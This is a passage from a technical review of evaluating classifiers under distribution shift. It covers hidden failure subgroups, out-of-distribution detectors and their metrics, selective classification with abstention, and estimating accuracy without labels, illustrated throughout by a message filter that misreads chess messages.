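Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their findings hold with rank correlations. This is true for the X-rays and the online comments, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for one of the two hospitals. For the 1,000 wildlife photographs it is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so the correlation of −0.77 probably depends on a few extreme models.

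### Could an optimiser find these subsets in noise?

All the correlations above come from models that were not used to select the examples. This matters because an optimiser with thousands of examples to choose from can probably produce a negative correlation for the models it works on, even if their mistakes are random. If OODSelect had only exploited chance patterns in individual models' mistakes, the negative correlation should have disappeared on new models. For the X-rays, it was weaker but still present even when the test models came from different architecture families.

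Random subsets don't reverse the trend either. On 55,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the correlation was 0.84.

To check whether their subsets were simply the hardest examples, the researchers also selected the examples that most models got wrong. The correlation on these was usually close to zero, presumably because almost no model gets the hardest examples right, so accuracy varies little between models. But on the 7,500 hardest X-rays it was −0.44, compared with −0.98 on the 7,500 that OODSelect chose. Difficulty may explain part of the effect, but not most of it.

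These controls hold out models but not images, which means OODSelect measures the correlation on the same images it selected. It outputs a list of images rather than a rule that could be applied to new ones, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether its next patient belongs to the subset.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so measured accuracy on mislabelled X-rays falls as models improve. However, general image-and-text models, used without further training, had a correlation of at least 0.94 on the selected X-rays, which counts against this explanation. If wrong labels had caused the reversal, the better of these models should have done worse on those X-rays too. But these models may read X-rays too poorly for their ranking to mean much.

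A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. Suppose every model classifies 50,000 of the 55,000 images correctly, and accuracy on the other 5,000 falls from 60% to 40% as ID accuracy rises. The correlation on the whole subset would be close to −1, but accuracy on the subset would fall only from 96.4% to 94.5%. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". In this example, the best average model would be the worst for the subset as a whole, but the choice of model would make no difference for most of the patients in it.

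It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appears in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. That difference is detectable but too small to characterize the subset. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the other subsets. One answer for the PACS sketches was "extreme weather conditions", and the researchers call the descriptions inconsistent.

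The subsets of X-rays and online comments are therefore very unlikely to be accidents of the models used to find them, but their cause and the size of the harm are uncertain. In one version of their paper's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of aggregation. In the conference proceedings, they write that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

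OODSelect also needs hundreds of models and a labelled set that the evaluator already knows to be OOD, so it would be of little direct use to an operator with one filter and a mixed test set. It is a tool for examining benchmarks, and its subsets have been released for others to test on.

### SHIFT: who is affected, and why

An operator whose classifier has got worse usually wants to know which people are affected and what changed. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a framework called SHIFT that tests both on labelled data from before and after a change. Let Z₀(x) be the classifier's expected error on input x under the old relationship between inputs and labels, and Z₁(x) its expected error under the new one. For any subgroup A, the rise in error is

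(E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and the new inputs. The part in round brackets comes from covariate shift within the subgroup. The rest comes from concept shift, a change in P(y|x).

SHIFT first tests whether either kind of shift has raised the error in any subgroup by more than a tolerance τ. The user chooses τ and a minimum subgroup size ε in advance, so that SHIFT doesn't flag trivial changes. If it finds such a subgroup, it then tests whether a change in only one or a few variables could explain the rise. A variable remains a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small sample tends to leave more of them.

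In one case study, a model trained at an academic hospital predicted which patients would have an unplanned readmission. At a safety-net hospital, which served a different population, its accuracy was 6.1 points lower on average. SHIFT found a subgroup, 41.8% of the patients there, in which accuracy was 15.4 points lower. The number of emergency department visits was the leading candidate cause for both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable from their records differently. After a correction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Retraining the model might have hidden the data error without fixing it.

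SHIFT would be a poor fit for the message filter's hidden group because it requires a subgroup to exceed a minimum size in both the old and the new data. Singh and colleagues set that minimum at 5% in their simulations. The hidden messages make up 1% of the new data and none of the old.

### The statistical price of small groups

Small groups give imprecise results. The 90.0% detection rate for subtle hip fractures comes from only 38 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 96%. For all 643 fractures, the interval is about 97% to 99%.

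A second case study by Singh and colleagues has the same problem. They moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana and compared ways of updating it. In one subgroup, ordinary retraining gave an AUC of 0.42 (interval 0.25–0.59), and an update guided by SHIFT gave 0.66 (interval 0.47–0.84). The intervals overlap, so the advantage in this subgroup is uncertain. The AUCs for the whole population had intervals only about 0.04 wide.

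Worst-group accuracy is also biased, because the lowest of many noisy results is usually too low. Suppose a filter is 95% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 messages from each. The measured worst-group accuracy will average about 89% by chance alone. Adding more groups would lower it further, even if the filter were just as accurate on them.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated checks do. With 20 independent groups and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups allows each a risk of 0.25% and brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but the evaluator will then miss more moderate failures in small groups.

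A complete failure is much easier to confirm. If the filter is normally 95% accurate, the chance that it misclassifies six out of six independent messages from one forum is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million. An evaluator who checked a million forums of this size would still have less than a 2% chance of seeing this by accident.

That calculation is valid only if the evaluator defined the group without looking at the mistakes. A cluster made up only of errors has an accuracy of zero, whether or not its members share a cause. SHIFT avoids this problem by using one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other to test it, which leaves less data for each step. In simulations with 8,000 examples from before the change and 8,000 from after it, SHIFT detected a covariate shift affecting one subgroup in 94% of runs, but a concept shift in only 56%.

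An evaluator of the message filter could split the test set in the same way, which would put about 50 of the hidden messages in each half. If many of the confident mistakes in the first half are on messages about chess, the evaluator can pick out every chess message in the second half and check how the filter did on those.

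## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining on them

Finding the chess messages by reading the filter's mistakes requires labels and someone to notice what the mistakes have in common. An OOD detector, which needs neither, scores how unfamiliar an input is, separately from the class prediction, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain by withholding its prediction and sending the input to a person or a safer default.

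### Scoring unfamiliarity

Many detectors reuse the classifier's own outputs. A neural network with K classes computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability the network assigns to any class, so a low MSP means the network is unsure. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used MSP to detect both wrong predictions and OOD inputs, but warned that it is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation.

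For example, the message filter has two classes, so its MSP is the larger of the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless". If the filter gives each of the 100 hidden messages a 1 − 10⁻⁸ probability of being harmful, their MSPs are higher than those of virtually all familiar messages. An MSP detector would therefore rank the hidden messages among the most familiar in the test set.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement, keeps information that softmax discards:

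E(x) = −T × log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T),

where T is a constant, often 1. Higher energy means a less familiar input. Logits of 10 and 2 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 5 and −3, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are about −10 and −5, so the second input counts as less familiar. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had an MSP of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

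Other detectors measure distance between features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis method calculates the mean features μ_c of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those means. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

score(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the feature vector of input x. A step in a direction where familiar features hardly vary adds more to the distance than the same step in a direction where they vary a lot. Nearest-neighbour methods instead use the distance to the closest training examples.

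### Grading a detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of two datasets, one in-distribution (ID) and one out-of-distribution (OOD). Here, AUROC (also called AUC) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random ID input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

AUROC and FPR95 can give very different pictures of the same detector. Suppose the filter gives all 100 hidden messages a score of 2.0, which makes their MSP 76%. About 7.6% of familiar messages have a lower MSP, so the detector's AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar messages flags only those with an MSP below about 69%, so all the hidden messages get through and FPR95 is 100%.

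AUROC and FPR95 disagree less sharply in real results. Averaged over six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with Liu and colleagues' energy score cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On a dataset of textures, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53% although AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports detectors with a useful AUROC for some kinds of anomaly but a weak FPR95 overall.

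FPR95 has two definitions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. *What Information Matters?* (2026) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. If the OOD scores spread twice as widely as the ID scores and average three ID standard deviations higher, FPR95 is 25% under the first definition and 61% under the second. An operator can set the first threshold in advance from ID data alone, but setting the second requires a sample of the OOD data, which the operator of a deployed system rarely has.

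### When only one input in a hundred is unfamiliar

A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and flags 60% of OOD ones has an AUROC of 0.91 if the scores for both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance. But in a stream of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, it would flag 60 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs, so only 11% of its 555 flags would be correct.

| OOD share of the stream | Flags per 10,000 inputs | Flags that are right |
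|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,250 | 92% |
| 10% | 1,050 | 57% |
| 1% | 555 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 506 | 1% |

The AUROC is the same in every row. For this reason, *What Information Matters?* calls it overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare and recommends AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD inputs as the positive class, this detector's AUPR is about 0.91 when half the inputs are OOD and about 0.23 when 1% are. Because AUPR depends on the share of OOD inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel list a random detector's AUPR beside each of their results.

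Whether 11% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A system that automatically refuses every flagged input would reject 495 familiar inputs to stop 60 unfamiliar ones. The same list is useful to an evaluator looking for a hidden group, because reading its 555 inputs turns up 60 unfamiliar ones, while a random sample of that size would contain five or six. The total also exceeds the 500 flags expected from purely familiar data, and tests on whole batches rely on this kind of excess. For half of its flags to be correct while still catching 60 unfamiliar inputs, the detector would have to flag no more than 60 familiar ones, or 0.6% of all familiar inputs.

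### One threshold for every kind of unfamiliar input

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that the usual metrics measure how much the ID and OOD scores overlap but not how far apart they are. If one detector gives every ID input a score of 0.1 and every OOD input 0.9, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, both have an AUROC of 1. Almost any threshold works for the first detector, but a small shift in the second detector's scores could put many inputs on the wrong side of the threshold.

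They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) for scores between 0 and 1. At each threshold t, add the share of ID inputs that score above t to the share of OOD inputs that score below it, then average over all thresholds and halve the result:

AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ [FPR(t) + FNR(t)] dt.

Lower is better. The two detectors have AUTCs of 0.1 and 0.49. The integral also has a simpler form, because the average share of ID inputs above a random threshold is just their mean score:

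AUTC = ½ (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score).

AUTC therefore depends only on the two means, and a developer can improve it by rescaling the scores without changing any decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling affects it and advise also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold.

Their own data show that AUTC can favour the detector that misses more OOD images. They compared ODIN, which is based on MSP, with SNGP, which uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the OOD images from tinyImageNet, and SNGP accepted 14.1%. Yet SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 0.264 against 0.336, because it gave familiar images scores close to zero.

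The advice about thresholds is easier to accept than the metric. Benchmarks often treat each OOD dataset as a separate task with its own threshold, but a deployed detector uses one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore choose a single threshold, using either ID data or OOD data kept out of the final test, and apply it to every OOD dataset. With a single 95% threshold, ODIN accepted as ID 4% of tinyImageNet images, 11% of images from a scene dataset and 51% of house-number images.

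### What a classifier's features can reveal

A better threshold doesn't help if the scores carry too little information about novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is usually the case. A detector built on a classifier measures whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, neither of which is the same as coming from a different distribution.

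In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped because a network can learn to tell cats from aeroplanes without learning anything that separates cats from dogs.

To estimate how much the features themselves limit detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features labeled as ID or OOD, information no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets, though a more flexible one might do better. When they kept only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD dataset from the ID data, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one OOD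 dataset made detection worse on others.

Confidence-based detectors can mistake familiar inputs for OOD ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, contain several objects, so a good classifier should have low confidence on them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD ones, confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of such detectors was over 60%.

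The common remedies help only partly. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection on most OOD datasets but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice. Larger networks trained on more data did better, though even the largest had an error of over 5%, which Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features.

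One could also model the familiar data and flag improbable inputs. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data assigns the same low probability to very low values as to very high ones, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left assigns lower probability to higher values, which happens to be the right order here, and its AUROC is 0.92. The best detector depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, which can't be learned from the familiar data.

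This argument is strongest for new classes that resemble old ones. It doesn't imply that detectors never work, and Li and colleagues accept that some do reasonably well on benchmarks. How well those results predict performance in a new application is a separate problem.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

A benchmark can be wrong about which inputs are unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an example from an audit of a detector on scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it rated the supposed OOD documents as more familiar than the ID ones. But the OOD documents were memos, which were in both the network's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. The benchmark therefore penalised the detector for correctly rating memos as familiar.

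After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the audited detector's AUROC was 0.911. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and that of a nearest-neighbour method rose from 0.634 to 0.924. The audited detector was therefore no better than these standard methods, which the faulty test had made hard to see.

Balachandran also proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the network. If a classifier given the ID and OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, but the best detector without labels has an AUROC below 0.65, the OOD class may have leaked into the training data. The check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. On 24 standard pairs of datasets, it raised one alarm, for a pair known to be difficult. Such leaks therefore seem to be a risk mainly for people who build their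 own test by relabelling one of their classes as unfamiliar.

Standard datasets can also overlap. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same photograph in ImageNet and in a dataset that researchers commonly use as OOD data for it. Their main finding is that a detector's rank on one benchmark doesn't carry over to other data. They tested seven detectors for vision-language models, which match images to written class names, with 17 different datasets as the familiar data. On at least one of these datasets, every detector had an FPR95 of 89% or more, meaning it let through at least that share of OOD images.

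De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence. "Level" is how well an image matches its best class name, and "sharpness" is how far that match exceeds the others. A softmax detector uses only sharpness because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and −3. With bird species as the familiar data, FPR95 was 23% for a softmax detector and 2% for one based on the largest logit, but the softmax detector did better on ImageNet. Changing only the vision-language model also changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

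To fix this, they convert the detector's score, level and sharpness to percentiles of the familiar data and use the lowest, so an image has to look familiar on all three measures. This lowered the softmax detector's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, which means it still accepts nearly a third of unfamiliar images as familiar.

In medicine, detectors can fail when a classifier is more confident on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, videos of surgery and brain scans. One classifier identified instruments in gallbladder operations. Its "grasper" predictions had an average confidence of 79% on familiar video and 94% on video of robotic operations on pigs' kidneys, which used instruments absent from its training data. Detectors that relied on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the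 kidney videos, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Across the three medical benchmarks, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.53 on unfamiliar data that resembled the familiar data. Feature-based methods tended to do better, whereas output-based methods did better on everyday photographs. The top method, a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses every layer of the network, reached 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead. The method uses examples of OOD data for tuning, and it seems to respond mostly to changes in scanner and staining. Its performance fell sharply when only the cell type differed.

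### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Some of these failures may not matter. One of Gutbrod and colleagues' OOD datasets consists of surgical video with moderate smoke, often in parts of the picture without an instrument. A detector that misses the smoke scores badly on the benchmark, but the classifier may still identify the instrument correctly. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another treated more than 95% of a second dataset as familiar. That dataset has the same task and labels, so many of the model's confident answers may have been right.

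*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that most research on OOD detection has the wrong target. The research is usually justified as a way to catch classifiers' failures on unfamiliar data, but the benchmarks reward detectors for flagging unfamiliar inputs whether or not the classifier's prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier sorts apes from bears. An OOD benchmark would reward a detector for rejecting a correct label on an unfamiliar species of ape, and for accepting the label when the classifier mistakes a familiar bear for an ape.

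The message filter makes 595 mistakes on the contaminated test set, 495 on familiar messages and 100 on hidden ones. If the operator withholds predictions on the 555 messages that the OOD detector flags, this removes 60 errors on hidden messages and, if the detector's false alarms are unrelated to the filter's mistakes, about 25 on familiar ones. The error rate on the remaining messages is 5.4%. If the operator instead withholds the filter's 555 least confident predictions, this removes about 218 errors and the error rate falls to 4.0%, but all 100 hidden messages remain.

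Confidence is better here for finding mistakes in general, while the OOD detector is better for finding inputs from the chess forum. Operators who want fewer mistakes overall should therefore use a different tool, and evaluate it differently, from those who want to protect the forum.

### The risk-coverage curve

A selective classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold τ. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as τ changes.

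If predictions made with higher confidence are more likely to be correct, the error rate falls as coverage falls. The table shows how the message filter's error rate changes with coverage when the filter is most confident about the 100 hidden messages.

| Coverage | Error rate on the original test set | Error rate with the hidden group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
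| 10% | under 0.01% | 10% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 100% |

Accuracy corresponds to the first row, where the hidden group adds less than one point. In the rows below, the group makes up a growing share of the answers. A curve that turns upward at low coverage is a sign of confident mistakes.

The usual summary is the area under this curve, AURC. With n inputs in order of confidence, most confident first, let k(i) be the number of errors among the first i. Then

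AURC = (1/n) Σᵢ k(i) / i.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the error rate to expect if somebody picks the coverage at random. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. A mistake on the most confident input counts in every term of the sum, and the first few terms have very small denominators. They propose dividing by the total number of inputs instead:

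AUGRC = (1/n) Σᵢ k(i) / n.

The fraction k(i)/n is called the generalized risk, the chance that the classifier answers a random input and gets it wrong. AUGRC averages this risk over all levels of coverage.

Suppose two filters each classify ten messages and get two wrong. The first filter's errors are its most and least confident predictions, so its selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, then 2/10. Their average, the AURC, is 0.303, and the AUGRC is 0.11. The second filter's errors are its fourth and fifth most confident predictions, which give an AURC of 0.194 and an AUGRC of 0.13. Lower is better on both measures, so the second filter is better by AURC and the first is better by AUGRC.

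Such disagreements are common in practice. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the methods' rankings on five. AURC can get worse when the classifier becomes more accurate but ranks its predictions by confidence equally well.

AURC's extra weight on confident mistakes makes it more sensitive than AUGRC to a hidden group. The 100 messages raise the message filter's AURC about tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.062, and its AUGRC threefold, from 0.005 to 0.015. But AURC also reacts strongly to labelling errors. One wrong label on the most confident of 10,000 messages adds about 0.001, a sixth of the original value. AUGRC is therefore the safer choice for ranking methods.

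### Which scores predict mistakes?

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from several fields that had rarely been tested against one another. The methods included OOD detectors, networks trained to predict their own errors, and the plain softmax baseline, MSP. The test data included familiar images, distorted images, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes.

No method beat the softmax baselines across this range. On wildlife photographs with a shift within the known classes, one network had an AURC of 0.071 with MSP and 0.170 with Mahalanobis distance. OOD detectors did better than the baselines mainly on new classes from a very different setting. Their advantage mostly disappeared on closer new classes. One exception was a digit classifier tested on digits it had never seen, where Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 0.124 and MSP had 0.147.

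MSP's earlier poor reputation may be partly due to rounding. Computers often store probabilities with 32 bits, which cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻⁸ from 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that one accurate network's MSP rounded to exactly 1 on 82% of its test images, so those images could not be ranked by confidence. Storing the probabilities with 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.859 to 0.949.

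### The distance from an ideal abstainer

MSP can be the best available score and still be a poor one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real selective classifiers with an ideal one that answers every input it would get right before any it would get wrong. If the accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

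1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a.

The message filter is 95% accurate on its original test set, so an ideal version could answer 95% of messages without a mistake. The real filter gets 3.1% of its answers wrong at that coverage. The excess AURC, or e-AURC, is the area between the real and ideal curves over all levels of coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap with five parts:

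gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking errors + sampling error + imperfect training and shift.

The bound divides a classifier's errors among five possible sources: inputs too ambiguous for any classifier to always get right, a model that is too simple, poor ranking of its predictions, noise from a small test set, and a final category that covers both training that stopped short of the best solution and test data that differ from the training data. These sources can interact, so the bound is more useful as a checklist than as an exact breakdown of the errors.

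Ordinary recalibration therefore does little to reduce the gap. If every confidence value changes but their order stays the same, the classifier answers the same inputs at each coverage and makes the same mistakes. Temperature scaling can't change the order with two classes and can change it only slightly with more. In tests on photographs with 100 classes, it clearly improved ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging their predictions changes the order.

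The gap widened when Rabanser and Papernot distorted the test images more heavily and when they tested a cancer classifier on slides from another hospital. In an extreme case, Lehmann and colleagues' satellite classifiers gained nothing from abstaining under heavy distortion. Abstention therefore becomes less reliable under distribution shift, when operators most need it.

### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, propose adding to MSP only the information it lacks. They observe that MSP reduces all of a network's features to one number, so in a network with 768 features, a small change in any of 767 directions leaves MSP almost unchanged. But combining MSP with a distance method usually gains little, because much of what distance methods measure in those features is how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects.

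Their method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance from a new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the MSP into percentiles, s_r and s_m, using familiar validation data, and combines them:

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

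A low percentile means a less typical image or a less confident prediction. The weight w also comes from familiar data. It was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so MSP had the most influence.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, each under 77 shifts. It matched or improved on MSP's e-AURC in 382 of the 385 combinations. In the other three it did worse, but by no more than the variation between repeated runs. The table shows the average AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones under shift.

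| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The two OOD detectors trail MSP on every network, which supports the conclusion Jaeger and colleagues reached four years earlier. CANARY's advantage is consistent but small, less than one point of AUROC in each column. The combinations behind the count of 382 are also not very varied, since 375 of the 385 are artificial distortions of the same images, 15 types at five strengths. The gains were larger on natural shifts, such as drawings and unusual photographs, and on networks with a weaker MSP. On a different set of 100 classes, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 136 of 150 combinations, but another detector had a higher average.

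Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident mistake on an input that looks typical of the wrong class, and they suggest adding signals from outside the classifier's features, such as simple checks on the raw input. The message filter makes this kind of mistake on the hidden chess messages if "White attacks Black" produces the same features as a real threat. The name of the channel a message came from might be enough to catch it.

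## Estimating performance on shifted data without labels

An OOD detector scores one input at a time, but an operator with a month of unlabelled messages may want to know the filter's overall accuracy on them. Working this out requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, however many messages there are.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 messages talk about White attacking Black, and the filter flags all of them with near certainty. They could be harmless messages from chess players, or the same words could be threats from users of a racist forum. If the filter makes 495 errors on the other 9,900 messages, which are familiar, its accuracy is 94.05% in the chess case and 95.05% in the forum case. Its scores are identical in both cases, so any estimate that uses only the unlabelled messages is identical too, and it must be wrong by at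 least half a point in one of them. If every message were of this kind, the true accuracy would be 0% in the chess case and 100% in the forum case.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for prediction sets. They want the sets to contain the true label at a target rate, such as 90%, in each class separately. A score measures how badly a class fits an input, and the set contains every class whose score is no higher than that class's threshold. For the class "harmful", the argument runs as follows:

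1. Take two regions of the new inputs, A and B. In B, a threshold q is just high enough to include "harmful" for 90% of messages. In A, "harmful" fits so badly that every score is above q by at least some gap γ.
2. In the first world, all the harmful messages are in B, so the threshold q is enough.
3. In the second world, many harmful messages are in A as well, so the threshold has to rise by at least γ.
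4. A rule that sees no labels produces the same sets in both worlds. To reach 90% in the second, it must include "harmful" for many messages in A, and in the first world all of those inclusions are useless.

Suppose that in the second world every message in A is harmful, and these make up a fifth of all harmful messages. Even a rule that never misses a harmful message in B must then include "harmful" for half the messages in A. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, and neither does collecting more unlabelled data, which only improves the estimate of P(x).

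The proof allows the labels to change in any way. Han and colleagues stress that the proof doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or some other stated link between old and new data, because such an assumption excludes one of the two worlds. Every method that estimates performance without labels therefore relies on such an assumption, whether or not its developers state it.

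### Tests for a shift, and shifts that do no harm

An operator can at least test whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test calculates how likely two samples from the same distribution would be to differ at least as much as the old and new inputs do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. Images have too many dimensions for this test, so in 2018 Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of first reducing each image to a few numbers. Using the softmax outputs of an existing classifier worked best. The test then detected 47% of simulated shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 66% even with 10,000.

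The message filter's hidden group is smaller still. It creates a gap of only 0.01 between the cumulative distributions, which would be significant at the 5% level only with about 37,000 messages in each sample. Counting extreme scores is far more sensitive, because familiar messages score above 7 about once in 20,000, while the hidden group adds one such score in every hundred messages. But neither test shows whether the hidden messages come from chess players or from people making threats.

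Many detectable shifts don't reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects turned through one half-circle and tested it on the other half. Their tests for shift detected the change, but accuracy didn't fall. The tests also detected a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the test set are a little more open.

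Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the new images came from two hospitals that used different scanners. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site. On two common distance measures, batches from both sites were about 25 times further from the reference than batches drawn from the reference itself. On Mahalanobis distance, they were about 130 times further at the first site and 270 times at the second. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first site but rose slightly at the second, even though the Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large there. A distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so it can't distinguish a shift that moves images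 towards the decision boundary from one that moves them away.

Guan and Zhou therefore propose monitoring the model's confidence, measured as twice the average distance between the predicted probability of a tumour and 0.5. Confidence fell by 0.05–0.06 at the first site and rose by 0.09–0.12 at the second, and the AUC moved in the same direction each time. However, the 40 batches come from only two hospitals, so they provide only two comparisons. The surgical-instrument classifier that was more confident on unfamiliar than on familiar video would have passed the same check.

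### Reweighting the old test results

Importance weighting turns old test results into an estimate for new data, on the assumption of covariate shift. The classifier is then as accurate as before on any given input, so

new accuracy = E_old[w(x) × correct(x)], with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

where correct(x) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a test set has 900 messages from one forum, on which a filter is 96% accurate, and 100 from another, on which it is 80% accurate. If each forum supplies half of the new messages, the weights are 0.56 and 5, and the estimate is 88%. It is also less precise. The 100 heavily weighted messages dominate the average, which is only about as reliable as one over 360 equally weighted messages.

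The weights are undefined for a source that never appeared in the old data, because P_old(x) is zero. An evaluator who reweighted only the familiar messages would still estimate the message filter's accuracy at 95%.

Under label shift, the operator can instead work out the new class proportions from the share of messages the filter flags, f:

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

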